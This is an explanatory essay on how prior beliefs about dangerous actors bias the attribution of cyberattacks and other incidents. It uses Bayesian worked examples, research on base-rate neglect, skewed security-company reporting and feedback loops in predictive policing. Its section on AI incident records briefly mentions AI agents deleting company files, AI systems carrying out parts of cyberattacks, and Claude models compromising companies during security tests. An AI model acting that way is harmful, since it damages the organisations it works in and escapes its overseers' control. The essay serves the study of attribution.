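# How Prior Expectations About Dangerous Actors Distort Threat Attribution

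## What attribution asks, and what a prior should contribute

Attribution is the judgement of what caused a harmful or anomalous event and who was responsible for it. Detectives make these judgements about shootings, intelligence services about sabotage, and security companies about network break-ins. Companies that build or run artificial intelligence must do the same when one of their systems does damage. A person may have directed the harm, the system may have malfunctioned, or it may have pursued something nobody wanted. Naming the wrong cause or actor can lead to punishing the wrong party and leaving the real cause unaddressed.

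Investigators usually start with beliefs about which actors are dangerous, what those actors want and how they tend to operate. These beliefs are a kind of evidence. If one gang carried out four of the last five robberies on a street, the police have good reason to suspect it of the sixth. But the same beliefs can also lead investigators to blame the wrong actor. Judging when this has happened takes care, because a sound expectation and a prejudice can lead to the same conclusion. Much of the careful writing on this problem concerns cyberattacks, where intruders routinely work through other people's computers.

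### The questions inside an attribution

Attribution involves several questions, and the first is whether anyone meant to cause harm. Herbert Lin's 2016 Hoover Institution essay, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, starts with errant behaviour, such as a car that does not slow down when the driver tries to brake or a missile that misses its target. The driver may have hit the accelerator by mistake, the missile's operator may have aimed at a shadow, or a programmer may have left a flaw in the code. Investigators have an attack to attribute only once they conclude that someone meant harm. They sometimes reach that conclusion from the behaviour alone, well before they have a suspect.

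Lin separates three questions that investigators face once they suspect foul play: which machine delivered the attack, who operated it, and who is ultimately responsible. He invents a case in which the answers differ. Someone takes remote control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. A man named George has broken into her machine from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but they did not talk about hacking.

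Technical forensics can lead investigators to Karen's computer and, with luck, to the one in Greece. That doesn't establish that George was at the keyboard, since someone may have stolen his login. Even a photograph of George typing wouldn't settle whether to blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for each, and that the choice rests partly on law and politics. Expectations also affect this choice more than any other step in attribution. Given the same evidence, an investigator who already regards Russia as the Pentagon's main attacker will trace the operation from George to Ivan, while a colleague who worries about China may stop at George's Chinese passport.

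A real investigation shows the same gaps. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a group of hackers that it called APT1, and Lin works through its reasoning. Mandiant's evidence about the machines was heavy traffic from internet addresses assigned to providers in Shanghai, and keyboards mostly set to simplified Chinese. It was confident about the online personas of the people involved, but much less confident about their real names. It pointed to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army as the sponsor, because the unit worked in the same area, had a similar mission and resources, and had a special fibre-optic connection from the state telephone company. The stolen material also came from industries that China had named as strategic. Mandiant declared high confidence, but conceded that a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers could be doing the same kind of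 work just outside the unit's gates. That alternative sounds absurd mostly because of background knowledge about who runs large spying operations in Shanghai, which is a legitimate use of a prior.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the task somewhat differently, into a tactical level (how the intruders did it), an operational level (what kind of attack and attacker this was) and a strategic level (who was responsible, and why). They expect uncertainty to increase from the tactical level to the strategic, and they warn that more technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answer more certain. In one of their hypothetical examples, Saudi investigators discover that the Cutting Sword of Justice, a group that claimed responsibility for a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, consisted of a few Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia. The investigators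 might be tempted to assume that Iran had given the orders, even if they had found nothing connecting the activists to Tehran. They would have evidence about who carried out the attack but only an expectation about who sponsored it, and a headline would present both as a single finding.

Suppose investigators are 95% sure an incident was an attack, 90% sure who the operators were if it was, and 70% sure who the sponsor was if they have the operators right. The chance that all three conclusions are true is the product of those figures, about 60%. Reporting only the 95% or only the 70% would overstate confidence in the whole account.

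Not every decision requires knowing who the attacker is. Robert Lee, in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks* (2016), distinguishes grouping similar intrusions under an invented name, such as "Sandworm", from true attribution, which names a person, organisation or state. Governments need true attribution when deciding how to respond to an attack. Defenders can learn a group's habits without knowing its nationality, and they would patch a vulnerability the same way whether the attacker was Chinese or Russian.

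### Bayes' rule and a worked example

At each of these levels investigators weigh competing explanations, and probability theory has a rule for doing so. The prior is the probability they give an explanation before considering the evidence in the present case. It often comes from a base rate, which is how often that explanation has been true in a class of similar events, called the reference class. The posterior is the probability they give the explanation after considering the evidence. They get from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

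Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explained the rule to fellow analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in its shortest form, R = P × L. The revised odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Written out for hypotheses A and B and evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. If the move is equally likely either way, L is 1 and the odds do not change, however alarming the move looks. Zlotnick calls evidence diagnostic when its probability differs between the hypotheses.

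Now suppose an intrusion has two known suspects. Based on past cases, investigators assign a prior of 70% to suspect A, 20% to suspect B, and 10% to everyone else combined. They then find an unusual feature in the attackers' code. The probability of seeing this feature is 30% if A was responsible, 60% if B was, and 30% if someone else was.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the feature | Product | Posterior |
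|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 58% |
| B | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 33% |
| All others | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 8% |

The products add to 0.36, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors, which total 99% because of rounding. In odds form, A started 3.5 times as likely as B. The feature is half as probable under A as under B, so A ends up 1.75 times as likely.

A is still the most likely culprit, because the clue favours B by only two to one, while the record favours A by seven to two. Continuing to suspect A is therefore correct, even if it looks stubborn. The clue should still lower the investigators' confidence in A from 70% to 58%. A second, independent clue with the same probabilities would put B ahead, at 50% against 44% for A. Two features that always appear together, because programmers copy them in one piece, count as one clue.

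The code points to B, so investigators should not report it as evidence for A. They can honestly say that A is the probable culprit based on its record, and that the code is modest evidence against this. A reader who distrusts the record can then recalculate the probability with a different prior.

In practice, figures like the 0.3 and 0.6 in the example are judgements. Rid and Buchanan note that some code modules are so common among intruders that finding one barely helps, which amounts to a likelihood ratio near 1. At the other end of the range are Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage industrial equipment, and Duqu, a later spying program. They shared key modules that were not widely available, and researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. But Rid and Buchanan put no numbers on this, and they distrust formal models in the field because a formula can suggest a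 precision that the inputs lack. Some of Zlotnick's colleagues made a similar complaint, that analysts would never agree on the exact figure. He replied that analysts disagree anyway, and that leaving the disagreement unspoken makes it no less serious.

That seems right, as long as nobody takes the 58% too seriously. The rule helps mostly by separating the judgement of the prior from the judgement of new evidence. In the trials that Zlotnick describes, analysts supplied a starting prior once and afterwards judged only likelihood ratios, while a machine updated the odds. They had to ask how probable each new report would be if each hypothesis were true, which they could do without defending their earlier opinions.

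### Neglecting the base rate

It is an error to ignore the prior and judge by the evidence alone, even if an investigator does so to avoid prejudice. Psychologists have studied this error for half a century. The best-known demonstration is the taxicab problem in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests under the same conditions show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

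The probability that the cab was Blue is 41%, though most people answer 80%. The prior odds of Blue against Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 are Green, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of them Blue. So only 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness would call Blue are Blue, which is 41%.

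Training does little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which 60 doctors and senior medical students at Harvard considered a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Asked for the chance that someone with a positive result is ill, almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%. The right answer, which 11 of the 60 gave, is about 2%, because the test flags about 50 healthy people for every sick one.

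People do use some base rates, however, especially those that suggest a cause. Tversky and Kahneman changed one sentence of the taxicab problem so that the two companies were the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The correct answer was still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%. The new sentence suggests that Green's drivers are reckless, and people take that kind of explanation into account even when they ignore bare proportions. Investigators probably do the same, so they may consider a state's reputation for attacking its neighbours and still overlook the fact that most odd events on a network are harmless. The experiment does not show that people give reputation too much weight, though, because even with reckless drivers in the story, the typical answer relied too much on the witness.

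Harmless events can vastly outnumber hostile ones, and people can forget this when judging whether anything hostile happened at all. Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works out how this imbalance affects automatic intrusion alarms on computer networks. It assumes a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 20 of the million records, or 2 in 100,000, then relate to an intrusion.

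At this installation, if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on just 1 harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, the figure would be 58%. The detection rate has little effect because harmless records so outnumber the others that the share of real alarms depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which most people would call excellent, about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so this means 100 false alarms a day against two real ones, and he remarks that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

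These results follow from assumptions, not from measurements of any network. Axelsson says that the starting probabilities are subjective, and his model includes only one kind of intrusion. When he compared published tests with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting it. The argument still holds with different numbers, as long as attacks are rare among the events that a detector examines. An alarm on such a network is a reason to check whether an attack occurred, but a poor reason to start asking which country was responsible. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

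### When a prior distorts

So investigators need priors, and using one is not a sign of bias. A prior distorts an attribution when it is wrong, when it omits the true explanation, when investigators count it twice, when it steers their search and they don't account for that, or when they fail to revise it.

A wrong prior matters more when the evidence is weak, as it usually is when analysts attribute an intrusion to a sponsor. Suppose that A's 70% came from a skewed record, and that the proper figures were 50% for A and 40% for B. The same code feature would then leave A at 36% and B at 57%, making B the more likely culprit even though the evidence is unchanged. Had the feature been 50 times as probable under B as under A, both priors would have led to B.

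Omitting an explanation does a different kind of harm. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations on the list, so no evidence can raise the probability of one that was left out. Double counting means using the prior once as a prior and again when judging what the evidence shows. For example, an analyst might doubt a report because it contradicts the favoured theory, then count the theory as unrefuted.

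The search is a harder case, because a prior may properly influence it. Lee's example is an analyst who believes that China is in the network and therefore looks for theft of intellectual property. But the analyst knows China only from operations that somebody has already noticed, and China also has teams that do other things. Lee at first thought that naming states does only harm at this level of work, but two colleagues persuaded him to soften this view. A team with too many suspicious emails and too few people has to choose which to examine first. If it guards the designs of a fighter aircraft, it makes sense to start with the countries that would want them. The team makes a mistake if it then forgets that its search was selective and treats the findings as if they came from a complete one.

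Failure to revise is the fault most easily confused with sound reasoning. When a cyberattack hit the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, the initial assumption was that it came from North Korea. That was a reasonable first guess, given relations on the peninsula. Miguel Alberto Gomez mentions the case in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Bias and Misperception in Cyberspace*, where he also describes "enemy images", settled beliefs that a certain actor always behaves in bad faith. He reports survey experiments in which participants read about an incident involving a known adversary and consistently blamed that adversary, whatever other information they had. Blaming a known adversary may be rational, but the degree of blame should change with the evidence unless the evidence is equally likely whether or not the adversary was responsible (a likelihood ratio of 1).

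A single wrong attribution does not prove any of these faults. Investigators who are justifiably 80% sure will still be wrong one time in five. Nor is it proof of a fault if the mistakes always accuse the usual suspect. In the worked example, someone who names A whenever the code feature turns up will be wrong in about 42 cases out of 100, and every one of those errors will accuse A, even though the reasoning was correct each time. A better sign of trouble is a gap between stated confidence and results, such as judgements made at 80% confidence that turn out to be right only 60% of the time. Finding such a gap takes a long series of cases in which the truth eventually came out. Ten cases are too few, because a perfectly calibrated investigator who makes ten independent judgements at 80% confidence will still get four or more of them wrong about 12% of the time.

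## How the record of past threats produces misleading base rates

The 70% prior for suspect A in the earlier example came from past cases, and investigators can only count cases that somebody noticed, attributed and recorded. Most analysts know these cases only through other people's attributions, security companies' public reports and the news, and they choose which ones to compare with the new incident. Each of these steps can shift the base rate substantially before anyone looks at the new evidence.

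### Choosing the reference class

Suppose someone plants spyware on the phone of an activist at a small human rights group, and investigators want a prior for which state did it. They could count all known state cyberattacks, only attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and non-profit groups), or only attacks on such groups in one country over the past year. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class to use. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain only four or five events, so a single mistaken attribution changes the base rate by 20 percentage points or more. A broad class gives a more stable base rate, but most of its events may have little in common with the new one.

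Two people who agree on the reference class can still get different base rates if they count from different records. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay compared public reports by commercial security companies with those by independent research centres, such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. The companies' reports named a state behind 40 campaigns against civil society, and in 35 of them that state was China, Russia or Iran. The independent reports named a state behind 17 such campaigns, and only 6 were attributed to one of those three.

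An investigator could therefore start with a prior that China, Russia or Iran was responsible of 88% using the company record, or 35% using the independent record. If a new clue is twice as probable when some other state did it, the clue halves the odds that one of the three was responsible. With the company record, the odds fall from 7:1 to 3.5:1, which is still a 78% probability. With the independent record, the probability falls to 21%.

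The base rate also depends on which years are counted, especially when behaviour is changing quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have, records whether the AI only assisted a person or carried out some of the attack itself. It lists the AI as carrying out some of the attack in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%), and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November (45%). The rate for the whole ledger since 2023 is 32%. The 2026 figure probably deserves the most weight, though part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

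### What security companies leave out

Maschmeyer and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the gap between the two records. Security companies sell private intelligence and protection services, and they give away public reports largely to advertise them. A researcher at one company told Maschmeyer's team that a public report needs "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before". The team also expected companies to prefer reporting on prominent victims and on attackers their customers already fear. Activists rarely buy expensive security products, and attackers can often succeed against them with simple tricks.

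To test this, they collected all the public reports they could find on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent centres. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Just 8 tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018. The companies reported three operations against civil society in Egypt and none elsewhere in Africa, while the independent centres reported twelve across five African countries.

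Companies often left out civil society even when they wrote about famous attackers. The sample contains 57 company reports on APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, and only 15 of them mention civil society. Yet the security company SecureWorks examined the targets of one APT28 campaign in 2016 and found that 36% belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41%. None of the five company reports on a lesser-known group, Tropic Trooper, mentions civil society, though the technical traces listed in one report include a web domain whose name refers to Tibetan news.

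These omissions can lead analysts to clear a guilty party as easily as to blame an innocent one. An analyst who had read only company reports might believe that APT28 rarely targets activists, and so treat an attack on an activist as evidence that another group was responsible. The skewed record would then distort the likelihood ratio as well as the prior.

The effect on the prior is easy to write down. If p(A) is the chance that an incident caused by A enters the record under A's name, and p(B) is the same for B, then:

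recorded odds of A against B = true odds × p(A) / p(B)

Suppose two threat actors, A and B, are equally active, but companies publish one in five of A's attacks and one in twenty of B's. A will account for 80% of the record, even if every published attribution is correct. Collecting more reports of the same kind will only make the misleading 80% estimate more precise.

This study does not establish the true shares. The independent centres look for attacks on civil society, and the authors acknowledge that this biases their record too. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab. China, Russia and Iran may well be the main culprits, as the authors allow. The figures are consistent with the commercial explanation but do not prove it. The sample also excludes the reports that companies sell to subscribers, which may be less selective. Even so, 88% and 35% are too far apart for an investigator to use either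 figure without asking how its compilers found their cases.

### When unclear cases go to the usual suspect

A record can also become skewed when analysts use it to settle unclear cases and then add the results to it. Suppose A and B each cause 100 incidents a year, and 40% of each attacker's incidents leave clear traces. Analysts correctly attribute 40 incidents to A and 40 to B, which leaves 120 unclear ones. They already think A is slightly more likely to be responsible, so they attribute all 120 to A. The record now lists A as responsible for 160 of the 200 incidents, or 80%, when A caused only 50%.

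A may have been the best guess in each of those unclear cases, but it is a mistake to count a 55% guess as a whole incident by A. The next year's investigators see A's 80% share of the record and assign unclear cases to A with more confidence. Even if A stopped attacking and B carried out all 100 incidents, they would attribute the 40 clear ones to B and the 60 unclear ones to A, so A would still have the larger share of the record.

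Now suppose that investigators split the unclear cases according to their current belief. If they think the probability of A is q, they credit A with a fraction q of the unclear cases. A's share of the next year's record is then:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × q = 0.2 + 0.6q

| | A's share if every unclear case goes to A | A's share if investigators split unclear cases by last year's share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting record | 80% | 80% |
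| After 1 year | 80% | 68% |
| After 2 years | 80% | 61% |
| After 3 years | 80% | 56% |
| After 4 years | 80% | 54% |

Splitting removes 40% of the remaining error each year, and A's share returns to 50%, the only value at which 0.2 + 0.6q equals q. All of the correction comes from the clear cases. If only 10% of incidents left clear traces, the share would take 18 years instead of four to come within five points of the true share, and if none did, it would stay at 80%.

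The table assumes investigators take q from the latest year alone. If they instead gave every year equal weight, starting with a single year at 80%, they would need more than a century to come within five points.

Splitting works here because A and B are equally likely to leave clear traces. Suppose instead that A is careless and leaves them in 60 of its 100 incidents, while B leaves them in 20 of its 100. A's share would then settle at 75%, its share of the clear cases, because its carelessness makes it look more active than it is. Recording clear and unclear cases separately is still useful. If A has half of the clear cases but 80% of the whole record, investigators should check why unclear cases are attributed to A so much more often than clear ones.

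### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Some of the best-known work on such loops concerns police software. PredPol, a system that several US cities have used, forecasts crime with a model borrowed from earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that the model suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere and so detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol.

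*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn of red and black balls, with each colour standing for one of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

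If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting mix, so the police never learn that the two are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with 11%. Another version of the simulation used data from Oakland, California, starting with 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in another. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent every patrol there. Giving residents' crime reports equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it.

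This loop is more severe than the one between A and B, because a neighbourhood without patrols adds nothing to the urn, whereas clear evidence against B kept arriving whatever investigators believed. Cyberattack attribution probably falls in between, because victims report some intrusions unprompted and analysts find others only when they hunt for a particular group.

Ensign and colleagues proposed giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to be in the neighbourhood where they found it. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the system should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the correct shares. The remedy requires knowing how hard the police looked in each place. Analysts of cyberattacks seldom have the equivalent information about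 their own records. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that discovered and reported crimes both follow the true crime rates, and they warned that the remedy might fail otherwise.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records. The feedback found in earlier work appeared again, but it could subside and then return as reported crime moved around the city. It also affected ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing in most scenarios, though its bias usually grew faster. With records of all crimes, PredPol mostly drifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier work, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't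 show whom it will disadvantage. The simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, which the researchers concede is untrue.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2018 field trial in which Brantingham and others compared days when PredPol's type of model chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. Brantingham's team found no significant racial difference in arrests, but did not measure whether patrols became more concentrated over the long run.

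Leaving out the data that depend most on where police look can weaken the loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field trial in Pittsburgh, excluded arrests and drug offences and relied on selected other crimes and emergency calls. Investigators of cyberattacks could likewise base their priors on intrusions that victims reported, and leave out those that analysts found while hunting for A. But victims' reports also have gaps. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others, which Semsar and colleagues summarise, software that used only victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime.

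### AI incident records as a source of priors

An investigator of an AI incident would like to know how often such incidents come from misuse (a person deliberately causes harm with the system), malfunction (the system fails through error) or misalignment (the system pursues something its developers and operators did not want). The most convenient figure comes from MIT's AI incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify entries in the public AI Incident Database. The tracker tags about half of reported incidents as intentional.

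That doesn't make 50% a sensible prior for every AI incident. Malicious actors form the largest category in the tracker, and most of that category is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the reported incidents. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom intends harm, but we learn very little from counting such cases about why an AI agent deleted a company's files. The share of intentional incidents also rose every year from 2021 to 2025, possibly because people misused AI more, the systems failed less, or journalists took more interest in deepfakes.

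An investigator would get a better base rate from incidents involving AI agents, but few are on record. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, puts only 11 of the 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026 under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least 13 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He tells readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

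The total also depends heavily on how people collect the incidents. The AI Incident Database's entry numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of that period, and *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes people curating it by hand on a tight budget. The OECD's automated news monitor lists about 19,051 incidents and hazards. Part of the gap comes from the OECD's inclusion of hazards, but investigators would still work with very different sets of events depending on which source they used.

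Both collections rely on news reports, so they probably miss some causes more than others. Hoffmann (2025) argues in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database over-represents attention-grabbing events and may under-represent what she calls integration harm, where nobody intends harm but deploying a system in a particular setting causes it. Companies also have reasons to keep malfunctions quiet. McGregor said in a 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, that companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but that product liability makes those records politically difficult to collect. He considers sharing information about security threats commercially simpler for companies.

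Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, while developers, service providers and users may each know a different part of what happened. As of November 2025, they counted only four jurisdictions with reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

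Misalignment is probably even harder to find in these records. A journalist can see that an agent deleted files, but usually needs the developer's logs to learn whether it misunderstood an instruction or worked around one. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before deployment, when a developer may be the only witness, although the AI Incident Database now includes reports of Claude models compromising real companies during security tests. The counts also depend on how unclear cases are classified. Hoffmann states that she assumes harm was unintentional in borderline cases unless there is evidence otherwise. That is reasonable for her purpose, but anyone who uses the resulting counts as a prior repeats the mistake of assigning every unclear case to A.

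*AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of its 289 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, so an analyst can drop the weaker cases and see whether a base rate changes. But 201 of the attacks have only one independent publisher as a source, and it cautions that it counts what people noticed and wrote up. It can help estimate how attackers use AI, but not how often a strange event turns out to be an attack rather than an accident, because it leaves out accidents.

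By the formula for recorded odds, if intentional harms were three times as likely as unintentional ones to enter the AI Incident Database, and made up 50% of its records, they would make up only 25% of actual harms. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it surely differs between voice-cloning scams and failures inside a company's network. An investigator can at least calculate the posterior using both 25% and 50% as priors. If the results lead to different conclusions, the case needs more evidence.

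## When the true explanation is not on the list

Even a perfect record of past incidents covers only the causes that somebody has identified. Investigators choose a list of explanations to compare, called the hypothesis set, and the true one may not be on it. They may never have heard of the culprit, or they may be weighing one foreign government against another when the cause was a worn-out part.

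### A prior of zero

Leaving an explanation off the list is the same as giving it a prior of zero. For an explanation H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the posterior is zero too, even when H predicts the evidence perfectly and every listed explanation makes it nearly impossible.

A closed list also hides how badly the listed suspects fit the evidence. Suppose investigators consider only A and B, at 79% and 21%, and then find evidence that had a probability of 0.01 whichever of the two was responsible. The likelihood ratio between A and B is 1, so the figures stay at 79% and 21%, even though neither suspect would normally produce that evidence.

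Now suppose they had reserved 5% for a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", under which the evidence has a probability of 0.2.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 38% |
| B | 20% | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 10% |
| Something else | 5% | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 51% |

The prior odds were 19 to 1 against "something else", but the evidence favours it by 20 to 1, so it ends up slightly more likely than A and B combined. If only 1% had been reserved for it, its probability would have risen to 17%, still enough for a careful investigator to look further.

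### How probable is the evidence under "something else"?

The weak point in this calculation is the 0.2. An investigator can study A's programmers to estimate how often they use a certain trick, but can't study "something else" in the same way. Its likelihood is an average over all the unlisted explanations, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate that average without knowing what those explanations are. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection about scientific theories. To say how probable an observation is if all current theories are false, one would have to know which theories people will invent later.

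Salmon proposed comparing only the named hypotheses. The odds of A against B in the table are 3.75 to 1 with or without the catch-all, so nobody needs the 0.2 to decide which of the two to investigate first. But a government considering sanctions against A needs to know whether A probably did it, and it can't work that out from the odds of A against B alone.

Investigators could instead report a range. The unknown likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, so the probability of the catch-all is between 0% and 84%, and that of A is between 13% and 79%. These ranges reflect the uncertainty but are too wide to act on. Investigators could narrow them by counting how often similar evidence appeared in past cases where the culprit was someone they had not considered. But few organisations keep such records, and the next unlisted cause may not resemble earlier ones.

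The most practical response is probably to split the catch-all into specific explanations, such as "a contractor's mistake", "a teenager showing off" and "a failed sensor". Each leads to predictions that somebody can judge, and each one added shrinks the vague remainder. Anyone who adds an explanation late should take its prior probability from the catch-all's share and then reassess the earlier evidence. They should also be suspicious of a good fit, since people usually invent late explanations to fit the evidence they already have.

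Investigators should worry when the evidence fits A much worse than it did in earlier cases where A was clearly responsible. They can check this without assigning a probability to "something else". Low probability alone is not a warning sign, because the exact sequence of entries in a long log file is extremely improbable under every explanation, including the true one.

### The car that won't start

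People who estimate the catch-all by feel tend to set it too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in a 1978 experiment with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Theirs covered reasons a car might not start. They report the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). One group of college students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and the instructions warned them that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

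| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | missing |
| Starting system | 20% | missing | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14% | missing | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | missing |
| Mischief | 5% | missing | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Correct figure for "all other" | 8% | 47% | 61% |

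The correct figures assume that students would move the probability of the missing causes into "all other problems" and leave the rest unchanged. In the first pruned tree, the missing branches had accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other" gained only 6. Students spread the other 33 points across the battery, the fuel system and the engine, almost exactly in proportion to their shares on the full tree. Bayes' rule would spread the probability the same way if the list had no catch-all, so these students came close to treating an open list as closed.

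In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An organisation with a short list of possible attackers may therefore underestimate how often it will be attacked, and also blame the wrong people afterwards.

Expertise helped somewhat. Slovic and colleagues repeated the study with mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Those who saw the full tree put 6% of failures under "all other", and those who saw the first pruned tree put 22% there, when the correct figure was 44%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but Heuer (1999), in the CIA textbook *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, says the effect in the same experiment was much greater among non-mechanics. Heuer's description fits the results better, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability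 to "all other" and the students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. The comparison included only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

Heuer expects intelligence analysts to do worse than the mechanics. The car problem was simple and neatly laid out, and an experienced mechanic could have noticed that the ignition system was missing from the list. Analysts nearly always lack some information, so a gap doesn't stand out. Heuer is extrapolating from mechanics to analysts, but this seems fair.

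### Why unlisted causes get too little weight

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A person judges how much support the evidence gives to a hypothesis H and to its alternative A, and the judged probability of H is:

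P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here, s stands for perceived support. People usually see more support for a description that lists specific possibilities than for a general one. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" seems more likely than "death in an accident", although both cover the same deaths.

Suppose an analyst sees 6 units of support for suspect A and 2 for "someone else". The analyst's probability for A is 6/8, or 75%. A colleague then replaces "someone else" with "another state, a criminal gang, an employee or anyone else". If the analyst now sees 4 units of support for this longer description, the probability for A falls to 60% without any new evidence.

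Tversky and Koehler also found that spelling out the favoured hypothesis raises its judged probability. An analyst who writes "A's army, A's intelligence service or hackers whom A pays" on one line and "other" on the next makes A seem more likely to be responsible, perhaps without meaning to. For the same reason, if separate teams each assess one suspect against "everyone else", their probabilities may well add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler found that the problem is worse when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, but investigators of a single attack usually have to give a probability.

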